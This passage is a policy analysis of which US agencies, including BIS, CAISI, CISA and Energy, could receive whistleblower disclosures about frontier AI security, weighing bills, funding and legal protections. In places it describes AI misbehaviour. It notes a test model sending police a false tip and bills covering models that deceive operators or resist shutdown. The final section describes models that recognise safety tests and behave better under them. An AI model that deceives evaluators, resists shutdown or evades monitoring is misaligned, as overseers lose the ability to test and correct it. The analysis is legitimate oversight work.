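### Staff, computers and security

BIS would have few staff to spare for this work. Its funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, according to GAO, but 104 of the 182 new positions went to the supply chain office. The part of BIS that reviews export licences gained one position, although the applications it processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. At the end of fiscal year 2024, about 9% of the bureau's positions were vacant.

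GAO criticised BIS's planning more than its size. BIS had no long-term workforce plan. It had produced a workload assessment in 2016 to guide five years of budgets, then stopped mentioning it in budget requests after the 2017 fiscal year. The employees associated with it had left by the time GAO asked. BIS also showed GAO a 2024 assessment that called for more enforcement and technical experts, but did not show the model behind its numbers. Because BIS could not show how many people its existing duties require, it would struggle to say how many more it would need to receive AI security disclosures.

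The shortage limits enforcement. In June 2025, Grunewald found that one export control officer was responsible for investigations and inspections across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In July 2026, Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq. The president's 2027 budget request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 enforcement positions.

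IAPS replies that insiders would bring BIS more and better leads, with context and evidence that save investigators time. This is plausible for smuggling, where one shipping record can establish most of a case. Such detail helps less with the engineer's report, which would require staff who understand a developer's security.

A small specialist unit would be a better answer. At the 2024 clearinghouse proposal's estimate of $8 million a year, it would cost roughly 4% of BIS's $191 million budget for 2025. Congress could protect that money so that managers could not move the unit's staff to chip smuggling cases when those piled up. BIS would still have to recruit AI security specialists, whom every other candidate agency would also want.

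The bureau's computer systems are another problem. BIS processes licence applications on an unclassified system and passes them to the Defense, Energy and State departments through a classified one. It keeps background reports on foreign buyers on a third, a classified website that few people in the other departments can open. Energy officials told GAO that they did not always know whether such a report existed. BIS acknowledged that no single system held everything the reviewers wanted, and asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget request to begin modernising. These systems were not built for disclosures, so a new unit could have its own system, but BIS would still have to buy and maintain it.

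Hackers have also broken into Commerce Department systems. In 2006, an attack through servers in China led BIS to replace hundreds of its computers. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. The 2006 attack is too old to reveal much about BIS's current defences. The 2023 hackers exploited a weakness in Microsoft's email service and also reached the State Department, so their intrusion is better evidence against sending disclosures by ordinary government email than against BIS in particular.

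### Passing a warning to other agencies

According to the 2024 clearinghouse proposal, BIS probably could not share information obtained under section 705 of the Defense Production Act on the scale a clearinghouse would need.

This objection applies mainly to company reports. If section 705's confidentiality clause does not cover the engineer's unsolicited message, BIS could share it more freely, but she would have less protection against officials revealing it. The clause would matter again if BIS wanted to send the Energy Department her message together with her employer's earlier survey answers.

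Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, Commerce could share information that might identify an informant with law enforcement and national security agencies, but only when it considered sharing necessary for export control. American recipients would have to keep the information confidential. If a tip about smuggled chips also revealed that a model could help to make a biological weapon, officials might have to remove anything that could identify the informant before warning health agencies. Congress would need to widen this permission if it extended the Act to AI security.

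GAO's audit suggests that a better law might not be enough. Export control law already supports sharing information between agencies, yet officials in the reviewing departments told GAO they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start a formal dispute, because BIS then provided more information. Defense officials also said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting them. BIS said it had done so in five of the seven, because the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction.

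BIS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to give the other departments access to all the relevant information. It can't carry out some of the remedy itself, because the Defense Department runs the shared classified system. GAO was studying licence applications, over which BIS often disagrees with departments that want stricter terms, and officials might cooperate more readily over stolen weights. But the engineer's report would be useless unless it reached someone who could act on it, and BIS's record is weakest at getting information to those people.

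### Telling a bureau that can restrict the product

Developers might hesitate to confide in BIS because it can restrict what they sell. A company that remembers the licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might disclose less in a voluntary report.

Companies do sometimes report themselves to BIS, however. TSMC did so despite risking a penalty of more than $1 billion. The November chip rule also calls for voluntary disclosure by companies that violated an older restriction because they misread it. These examples show that companies will confess to a bureau that can punish them if they expect to fare worse by concealing violations. But TSMC came forward only after an outside firm had found the evidence. An AI developer would have less reason to report a security flaw that only it knew about.

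An employee's own hesitation is harder to overcome. She may want officials to fix one hole in the company's security without shutting down a product her colleagues have spent years building, and she may own shares that would lose value if they did. Thousands of people a year send tips to the SEC even though it can fine their employers heavily, which is partly reassuring. According to IAPS, three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had tried internal channels first, so many of them probably went to the regulator only after their company failed to respond. But the SEC can pay whistleblowers out of the fines, whereas telling BIS about a danger that breaks no law would bring her no reward and might cost her some of her savings.

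BIS could reduce this fear by promising not to restrict a model based on an employee's disclosure until government testers had confirmed the danger and the developer had been given a chance to fix it. The promise would need an exception for emergencies, and employees would worry about how officials might use that exception. BIS could also withdraw the promise at any time, so a cautious employee would want Congress to write it into law before relying on it.

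## The case for Commerce's AI testing centre

CAISI employs the government testers who would have to confirm such a danger, so the engineer might prefer to write to them directly. Transformer reports that CAISI's small staff is widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend.

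CAISI also has existing relationships with AI developers. According to the EA Crux Project, an online reference work, it signed its first model-access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official NIST web page describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research.

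These ties would help most with a disclosure about what a model can do. Suppose an employee tells CAISI that her managers are hiding a test in which a model helped design a biological weapon. If CAISI has access to the model, its staff can run a similar test. They test models routinely, so the developer might never learn that an employee's disclosure led to this test.

The engineer's report about the contractor would be harder to check, because testing a model doesn't show who can copy its weights. Staff who had tested the model could estimate how much damage a thief could do with it, which would help them decide how urgent her report was. But they could find out who had access only by asking the developer, which would have no duty to answer.

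### An office that cannot punish

CAISI cannot fine a developer or restrict its products, so companies may talk to it more freely than to BIS. The five developers it works with gave it access although no law required them to, which is reasonable evidence that companies will trust CAISI with sensitive material. It is weaker evidence that they would disclose a security failure, which could embarrass them in a way that an ordinary test of a new product would not.

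An employee who wants a security flaw fixed without the product being withdrawn might also prefer to report it to an office that cannot withdraw products. However, CAISI and BIS answer to the same Secretary, and Kessler told Congress that evaluating the risk behind the Fable 5 letter was CAISI's job. The Commerce Department could use an employee's report to CAISI to justify another such letter. To guarantee that it wouldn't, Congress would have to limit what the whole department could do with disclosures.

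CAISI also depends on the companies' goodwill. A developer that disliked its questions could stop providing models.

### Three proposals for company reports

In the summer of 2026, House members proposed three laws that would require developers to file incident reports with the Commerce Department. Each would send the reports to a different official.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft, a version circulated for comment before a bill is introduced. It would establish CAISI by statute and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal year 2027 to 2029. Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" to CAISI's director within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, failure of the measures meant to limit its risks, and loss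 of control of the model.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, believed that a reporting requirement would have better prospects as a separate bill, according to the trade news site PYMNTS, which cites Reuters. His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in the House in June, would have Commerce decide which models to cover, based mainly on their capabilities. Developers of those models would have seven days to report certain events and discoveries to the Secretary of Commerce. These include the theft of model weights, a model's attempts to deceive its operators or resist shutdown, and capabilities that could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or make weapons.

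If a report revealed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform the party leaders in both chambers and the chairs of six committees. In Moran's announcement, carried by the Gladewater Mirror as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, an example of a 48-hour case is evidence that a model can improve itself. Under the bill's text, such evidence would trigger the deadline only if it also presented an imminent or ongoing risk.

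Obernolte and Trahan introduced their own narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to this official within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Large developers would also have to send a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. This would revive part of the regular reporting BIS proposed in 2024, but under a different official.

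| | Great American AI Act (draft) | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if their revenue exceeds $50 million | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| With whom | CAISI's director | Secretary of Commerce | New Under Secretary for AI Security |
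| Deadline | 15 days | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or ongoing serious harm | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Law enforcement within 24 hours | No separate rule | Law enforcement within 24 hours |
| Who may see the report | Staff who need to know; state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce, other agencies and, for some reports, congressional leaders | Staff who need to know; state attorneys general who opt in |
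| Can an employee file? | Yes, as a member of the public | No provision | Yes, as a member of the public |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | No | No |

All three deadlines depend on when the developer discovers the problem. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. Police criticised the delay of about two months. Even if the tip had been a reportable incident, a 72-hour reporting period would not have begun until September.

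Both bills that contain the 24-hour rule present it as an exception to the ordinary deadline, so it is unclear whether a developer that had called the police would also have to report to Commerce. If not, the officials best able to understand the most urgent incidents might be the last to learn of them.

### How the bills would protect information

Hoefer points out that more candid incident reports are more useful, but they could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. Moran's bill deals with this problem most directly. It exempts reports from public records laws, bars anyone from using them as evidence against the developer that filed them, and bars governments from using them to regulate that developer. Governments could still use a report to respond to a danger or to punish a failure to report properly, and they could sue over the incident itself with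 evidence obtained elsewhere.

The bill would also let Commerce share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, which would have to observe the same limits. That would remove the doubt about sharing that affects information BIS collects under the Defense Production Act.

The Great American AI Act has similar rules for information that companies give CAISI for its testing and research. Those rules do not clearly cover incident reports, for which the draft requires CAISI only to guard against intruders and limit access to staff who need to know. The FRONTIER Act has the same requirements. Under both, any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports, which might improve enforcement but would give foreign intelligence services more offices to attack.

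### What the bills would do for the engineer

The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would each let members of the public, including employees of AI developers, report critical safety incidents confidentially. Officials "may" review these reports but would have to review every report from a developer, so an understaffed office could lawfully leave an employee's report unread.

Her report would also fit poorly. Her company gave the contractor's workers their access, so there has been no "unauthorized access" to the weights, and there may be no critical safety incident until somebody steals them. Moran's bill covers near misses, including serious incidents that were reasonably likely and that only luck or a user's lack of bad intent prevented. That could describe her situation well, but only the developer files reports under the bill, and her manager could argue that theft was never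 likely.

The Great American AI Act would protect her from retaliation if she reported what she reasonably believed was a violation of federal law on AI. The draft would also require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they secure their weights. If her company's framework promised to keep outsiders away from the weights, giving a contractor access could be a violation she could report.

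The protection may extend to dangers that break no law, because the draft refers to the section of the U.S. Code that protects civil servants who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. A court would have to decide how that test applies to a company engineer. Her protection would also depend on whom she told. The draft lists Congress, people inside the company, the Attorney General, "an appropriate regulatory official" and regulatory or law enforcement agencies. A centre that only tested models by agreement might not qualify. CAISI probably would, because the draft would give it power to make rules and license auditors.

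The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the *FRONTIER Act* leaves out the section on whistleblowers. Still, any of the three laws could indirectly help an employee in California. If her company concealed an incident it had to report, it would violate federal law, and section 1102.5 would protect her for disclosing the violation to CAISI or any other government agency.

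### BIS or CAISI under "the Secretary"

Moran's bill assigns its duties to the Secretary of Commerce, who may coordinate with other agencies, but it does not name a bureau to do the work. CAISI's staff could best decide which capabilities make a model dangerous and how to interpret reports about them, but BIS has more experience with the bill's other powers, which include subpoenas, investigations abroad and penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

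The most workable arrangement is probably for CAISI to receive and assess reports and for BIS to pursue companies that fail to file. If CAISI did both jobs, it would become an enforcement agency, and developers might grow more guarded with it. BIS would need CAISI's help to understand many of the reports if the Secretary gave it everything. But the division of work would be the Secretary's choice, and a successor could reverse it without asking Congress.

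The Great American AI Act assigns the role to CAISI. The FRONTIER Act assigns it to neither office, and its new Under Secretary would have to recruit technical staff or borrow CAISI's.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law in late 2026. Transformer reported in July that the Great American AI Act had almost no chance in this Congress because most Democrats thought it would override too much state law. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, but Trahan was still rewriting that bill in December.

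Two smaller bills would strengthen CAISI or its parent agency, NIST, without requiring companies to report. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI by statute and authorise $20 million for it, according to Transformer. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, from House Science Committee Republicans, describes a voluntary NIST programme for collecting reports of AI flaws. Running it would give NIST some experience receiving reports, though not necessarily protecting sources.

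### No statute and little money

CAISI's expertise is valuable only if the centre survives and can use it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised the centre. The executive branch created CAISI and could presumably close it or give its work to another office. An engineer who sent CAISI a confidential disclosure could not be sure who would hold that disclosure in two years.

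The Great American AI Act would only partly solve this, because its section on CAISI would expire three years after enactment. Support for a stronger centre extends beyond the president's critics to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (March 2026) urged Congress to authorise and fund CAISI and protect its mission from political turnover.

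CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026). Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funds at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. At the 2024 clearinghouse proposal's estimate of $8 million a year, a receiving office would take 80% of CAISI's regular budget, compared with about 4% of BIS's. Without new money, CAISI could take on the work only by giving up much of the testing that is the main reason to choose it.

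| CAISI's annual funding | Share that an $8 million receiving office would take |
|---|---|
| $10 million (regular budget) | 80% |
| $15 million (2026, with the loan) | 53% |
| $20 million (AI Security and Innovation Act) | 40% |
| $100 million (Great American AI Act) | 8% |

CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has much more money. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI has roughly $80 million. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If the funding ratio includes the loan, it implies a budget of almost $90 million for AISI, which is close to the Associated Press estimate.

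The difference seems to affect results. Transformer found that in their published documents about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported findings that the companies did not publish, so the comparison is not conclusive. But it gives an employee little public evidence that CAISI would find what a larger institute might miss.

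### Directors, publications and the White House

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources for this account, and a Commerce official who said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into the job, and links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Fall resigned after a few months. In November, the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director.

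Who holds the post matters to employees because the director decides whether to press a developer. If officials can lose the job because of where they used to work, the next director may be wary of a disclosure that would help or harm a company the White House has strong views about. A temporary director who also runs another agency has little time to build a new reporting office.

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports of such an order (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). CAISI could still receive disclosures in confidence, but it has no enforcement powers, and publication is one of the few ways it can put pressure on a company. If a developer ignored a dangerous test result, CAISI might no longer be able to make the result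 public.

In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP cited two former government officials who knew of the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The AP did not identify the office or establish what information it would receive.

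Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise the centre's work and lead officials to soften findings the technology industry disliked. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable episode gives the second view some support. With direct access to the president's advisers, CAISI might have persuaded them to wait for a proper comparison with other models.

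Britain's AISI offers another argument for keeping a testing body close to the head of government. Like Commerce's centre, it has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer finds that it has more influence across government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. This closeness has evidently not stopped AISI from finding flaws in leading companies' models.

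An informal arrangement is especially dangerous for a whistleblower, though. Business leaders took part in the contest over Fable, so an official who discussed her report at the White House might soon be talking to someone who knew her chief executive. Closeness to the White House would be safer under a written rule that let CAISI pass on the danger she described but not her name or other identifying details.

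### Whether CAISI could act

CAISI could currently respond to a disclosure by testing the model, calling the developer or passing the warning to another agency. That may be enough when a company wants to fix the problem and did not know how serious it was, but it would not help the engineer, whose manager already knows about the contractor and has decided to wait until after the launch.

The Great American AI Act would give CAISI a more useful power. Its director could require a large developer to undergo an extra audit by a licensed private organisation, which would have access to the company's records, systems and staff. An auditor who reviewed all outside access to the weights could find the contractor without revealing that anyone had complained. The developer would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but the Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day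 for violating its own published framework. CAISI could therefore act on disclosures while another department handled penalties, although an audit might be too slow when weights are exposed.

The industry dislikes this approach. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. Developers that have welcomed a centre without powers might welcome it less if it could send in auditors.

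The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary would also have to consult the new Under Secretary, but could act against that official's advice. Technical staff would therefore be guaranteed a chance to be heard, which CAISI seems to have lacked in June.

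Meanwhile, the administration has put the Pentagon in charge of designing a reporting process. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer, and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to design a way for them to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for developers, including channels for reporting incidents and near misses to all three agencies.

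CAISI might help to assess reports sent through NIST's channel. But the guidance concerns "control" incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and gets around its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. The engineer's report would fit neither definition, because the workers who might copy the weights are people, not AI agents.

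## The case for CISA or the Department of Energy

CISA's older programme for security vulnerabilities would suit the engineer's report better than the October guidance would. The law behind the programme, cited in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, lets the agency receive information about vulnerabilities "relating to critical infrastructure". A vulnerability can be a feature of hardware or software, or of a "process, or procedure", if it could help someone defeat a security control. Letting a contractor's workers copy the weights is a procedure, and a thief among them could use it to get past the company's other defences. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors that the government counts as critical infrastructure, so the law arguably covers frontier developers.

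CISA's main advantage is practice. Its staff already take reports from strangers, check them, and contact the company that can make the repair.

### How coordinated disclosure works

The 2024 clearinghouse proposal borrowed its method from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the private reporting of software flaws. CISA's process has five steps:

1. Analysts collect reports from finders, public sources and CISA's own research. They check that nobody has reported the flaw before, then open a case.
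2. CISA and the vendor, the company responsible for the product, assess how the flaw works and how much harm it could do.
3. The vendor develops a repair with CISA's help.
4. Users get time to install it.
5. CISA publishes a description of the flaw and advice on dealing with it.

The Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory does some of this casework. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how analysts there put the finder and the vendor in touch and help them correspond.

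If a vendor does not respond or refuses to set a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish the flaw 45 days after first trying to make contact, even if no fix exists. That gives CISA some leverage over companies it cannot fine. This leverage would be little use to the engineer, because publishing the flaw she reported would show thieves where to look. CISA would have to handle her report privately throughout.

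The reporting form would also cause her trouble. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for a product name, a version number and, if possible, a demonstration of the attack. The center, at Carnegie Mellon University, runs the form and an online platform called VINCE, which CISA sponsors. The engineer could give a pseudonym and ask for encrypted email. But unless she tells it not to, the center would share her contact details with the vendor, which is her employer.

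Once she had an account, she could see whether her report was pending, open or closed, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *For Reporters*. CISA also lets anonymous reporters join case discussions, but warns that anonymity limits their participation. CISA announced that a new platform, VINCE-NT, would launch on 17 September 2026 and would be required for all reports to the agency after 17 November. She should check the new platform's terms before sending anything.

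One worry about reporting a newly found software flaw to the government is that officials will keep it secret so that intelligence agencies can exploit it. They sometimes decide to do this through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but CISA states that reports to its disclosure programme do not go through that procedure.

### Incident reports within 72 hours

CISA will also soon receive compulsory reports from companies. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in critical sectors to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties depend on a final rule from CISA, which Congress wanted by October 2025. On 1 October 2026 the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final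 Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expected it to take effect in early 2027.

The rule will exempt many small businesses, but most frontier developers are probably too large to qualify. The theft of a model's weights would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, which companies must report. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, the company it attacked might also have to file a report, but it is less clear whether the developer running the agent would.

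The engineer's discovery would not have to be reported, because an incident must actually endanger information or a computer system "without lawful authority", and the contractor's workers have permission. If one of those workers later stole the weights and the engineer's managers hid a theft that the rule required them to report, section 1102.5 would probably protect the engineer for telling CISA.

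### Legal protection for what CISA receives

Three laws protect information that companies or individuals give CISA. The one that companies rely on most for voluntary sharing is temporary.

| Law | Main protection | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Shields those who share cyber threat information from lawsuits over sharing it | In force until 11 December, unless Congress extends it |
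| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Keeps voluntary submissions, including the sender's identity, out of public records | In force, with no expiry date |
| Incident reporting law of 2022 | Keeps incident reports out of public records and court evidence | In force, but compulsory reports await the final rule |

The 2015 law has the same initials as the agency, and lawyers often call it "CISA 2015". It also keeps shared business information confidential and lets competitors compare threats without breaking antitrust law, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026). The law has lapsed twice, first on 30 September 2025. Congress made the February 2026 renewal retroactive to cover the gap, but a company deciding whether to share information during a lapse could not count on that.

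Congress extended the law again in September 2026, this time only into December. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal over free speech concerns. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill.

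The engineer might have some protection under the 2015 law, because it counts individuals and employees as private entities and counts security vulnerabilities as threat information. But the law doesn't override private contracts, so her nondisclosure agreement would probably still bind her.

The 2002 law would be more useful for keeping her name secret, but she would have to attach a short statement asking for its protection. An official who then knowingly disclosed her information without authority would lose their job and could go to prison for up to a year. The law protects only information about the security of critical infrastructure, and it is uncertain whether a developer's store of weights qualifies. None of the three laws would stop her employer from firing her.

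### CISA's security record and staff

Hackers have broken into a CISA system that held the kind of information an agency receiving AI security disclosures would hold. In January 2024 they entered the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where chemical plants filed their security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses. They got in through a flaw in equipment made by the software company Ivanti, days after CISA had ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in the company's products. CISA said the files were encrypted and it had found no evidence that anyone took them, but it warned companies that the hackers might have had access.

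Luta Security, a firm that advises on vulnerability disclosure, describes a later lapse in which keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. The firm blames the lapse on a lack of procedures for routing and escalating problems. An office receiving AI security disclosures would need such procedures every day.

By mid-2025, CISA had also lost about 1,000 of the roughly 3,300 employees it had when Trump returned to office, according to press estimates. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said the government should restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with industry. The same article reports that the administration had frozen many of CISA's partnerships with infrastructure operators. CISA will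 find it harder to get a vulnerability fixed overnight at a company where it has lost its contacts.

The White House has not consistently treated CISA as central to AI security. The June 2026 order gave CISA several tasks, but October's announcement of the Super Intelligence Force did not mention the agency, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A new CISA unit to receive disclosures would need its own budget and would need the White House to take its warnings seriously.

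### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The June order, published in the Federal Register, directs CISA to help the Treasury run the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm software vulnerabilities, keep organisations from duplicating each other's searches, and help get fixes to users. AI models now find flaws faster than people can check and fix them.

The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026. A White House official said that engineers from industry and government would decide which flaws to fix first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House would not name the participating companies, although Anthropic has said it would take part.

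The clearinghouse was already operating when the White House announced it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. There is little public evidence of what it has achieved. In August, CISA described it as a software tool that checks AI-generated reports and removes duplicates. Reports that pass become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

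An individual can probably reach the clearinghouse only by reporting a software flaw. Suppose an employee learns that her company's model has found a serious flaw in hospital software and that her managers have told nobody. She could report the flaw through CISA's platform, though CISA's guidance sends people with ordinary vulnerability reports there anyway. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle does not replace the existing disclosure programmes or the separate channels for reporting an active attack. Neither the order nor CISA's description provides for reports about a developer's own security or a dangerous test result, so the engineer could not use the clearinghouse to report the contractor.

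Even a report about hospital software might be delayed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacked the analysts for a programme of this size. According to the article, reports could sit for weeks or months without more funding. Moussouris also pointed out that the Treasury has no experience coordinating repairs and no relationships with the people who find flaws. The Treasury knows the large banks, some of which were early users of Anthropic's Mythos model, but those relationships would not help it judge an engineer's warning about a developer.

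Participation is voluntary. At a Senate hearing the day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner called it a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen and said a purely voluntary system would endanger banks and national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The clearinghouse also depends on the 2015 sharing law. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration considered the programme "fundamentally at risk" if the law lapsed, Federal News Network reports.

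### Nuclear findings and the Department of Energy

The first argument for the Department of Energy is that other offices may not be allowed to receive some of the information disclosed. Officials normally classify only information that the government owns or controls, and it isn't secret until they do. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" as soon as anyone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. Read literally, this covers a weapon design that a model assembles from public sources for someone with no security clearance.

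The government tried to enforce that reading in 1979, when it sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had used no classified documents. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the rule can apply to information from public sources. No court is known to have applied the rule to the output of an AI model.

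If a tester at a frontier developer gets a model to produce what looks like part of a working nuclear weapon design, he may be committing a crime by emailing the transcript to an office whose staff are not cleared to read it. A private warning to a federal agency should not lead to prison under the Atomic Energy Act, because the Act's prison terms apply to people who pass on Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or with reason to believe that it will be used that way.

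Another section, which requires no such intent, makes it an offence for certain people, including current and former employees of federal contractors, to knowingly give Restricted Data to anyone not authorized to receive it. The penalty is a fine of up to $12,500. Several frontier developers have federal contracts, so their staff may fall under this section even if they have never done classified work. The federal trade secret immunity would not protect the tester, because it applies only to trade secret law.

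He could reduce the risk by reporting that the model had answered detailed questions about weapon design, without including the answers. Energy could then send someone with a clearance to collect the transcript, and its specialists could judge whether the design was dangerous or nonsense. Staff at CISA or CAISI without that expertise might be unable to tell, and could spread the information further by asking others.

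No similar rule automatically makes a biological or chemical weapon design secret when a private company's model produces one. An employee can usually describe such a result to a federal office without breaking secrecy law. But if she learned of it during a classified government test, she could normally report it only to people with both the required clearance and a need to know. Export rules could also restrict disclosure to a foreign national.

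Energy has practical experience with these limits. Its regulations cover Restricted Data that private citizens create without a government contract. Its nuclear weapons arm, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that it and the NNSA had built a classifier that distinguished worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. The NNSA had supplied a list of warning signs in a form that Anthropic's staff could use. An agency receiving AI security disclosures would need the same skill to tell a developer what to fix without revealing why the information is secret.

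The Department of Energy's laboratories also know how to guard models. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The security memorandum of June 2026 gives the department a reason to get to know developers' security teams. Its specialists could tell the engineer's company how to protect weights from a foreign intelligence service, but could not require it to follow their advice.

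The department would still be a risky choice for someone afraid of her employer. Its laboratories are working with the leading developers on a programme to use AI in scientific research, so officials might hesitate to antagonise a partner. The department also has a poor record with its own contractors. GAO reported in 2016 that it had issued only two violation notices in 20 years for unlawful retaliation against contractor employees. Hackers also entered NNSA systems in 2025 through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. The department said that the attack had affected only a few systems, and nobody is known to have obtained classified information.

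### Models that deceive their overseers

CISA's specialists understand software and networks, and the Department of Energy's understand weapons, but some of the most worrying disclosures would concern neither area. For example, a researcher might find that her company's new model recognises safety tests and behaves better during them than in ordinary use, and her managers might decide to release it anyway. Her disclosure would not involve a computer break-in or a model helping someone to build a weapon.

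The researcher could argue that CISA's definition of a vulnerability covers the model, because it is software that could help defeat a security control, the company's own monitoring. CISA includes AI among the technologies its disclosure programme handles. But the programme relies on vendors being able to fix a flaw and tell users to update. Nobody has a reliable way to remove deception from a model, and training that seems to remove it may only teach the model to hide it better. A CISA analyst would first have to decide whether the researcher's experiment showed deception at all, a question about AI behaviour that software security does not prepare people to answer.

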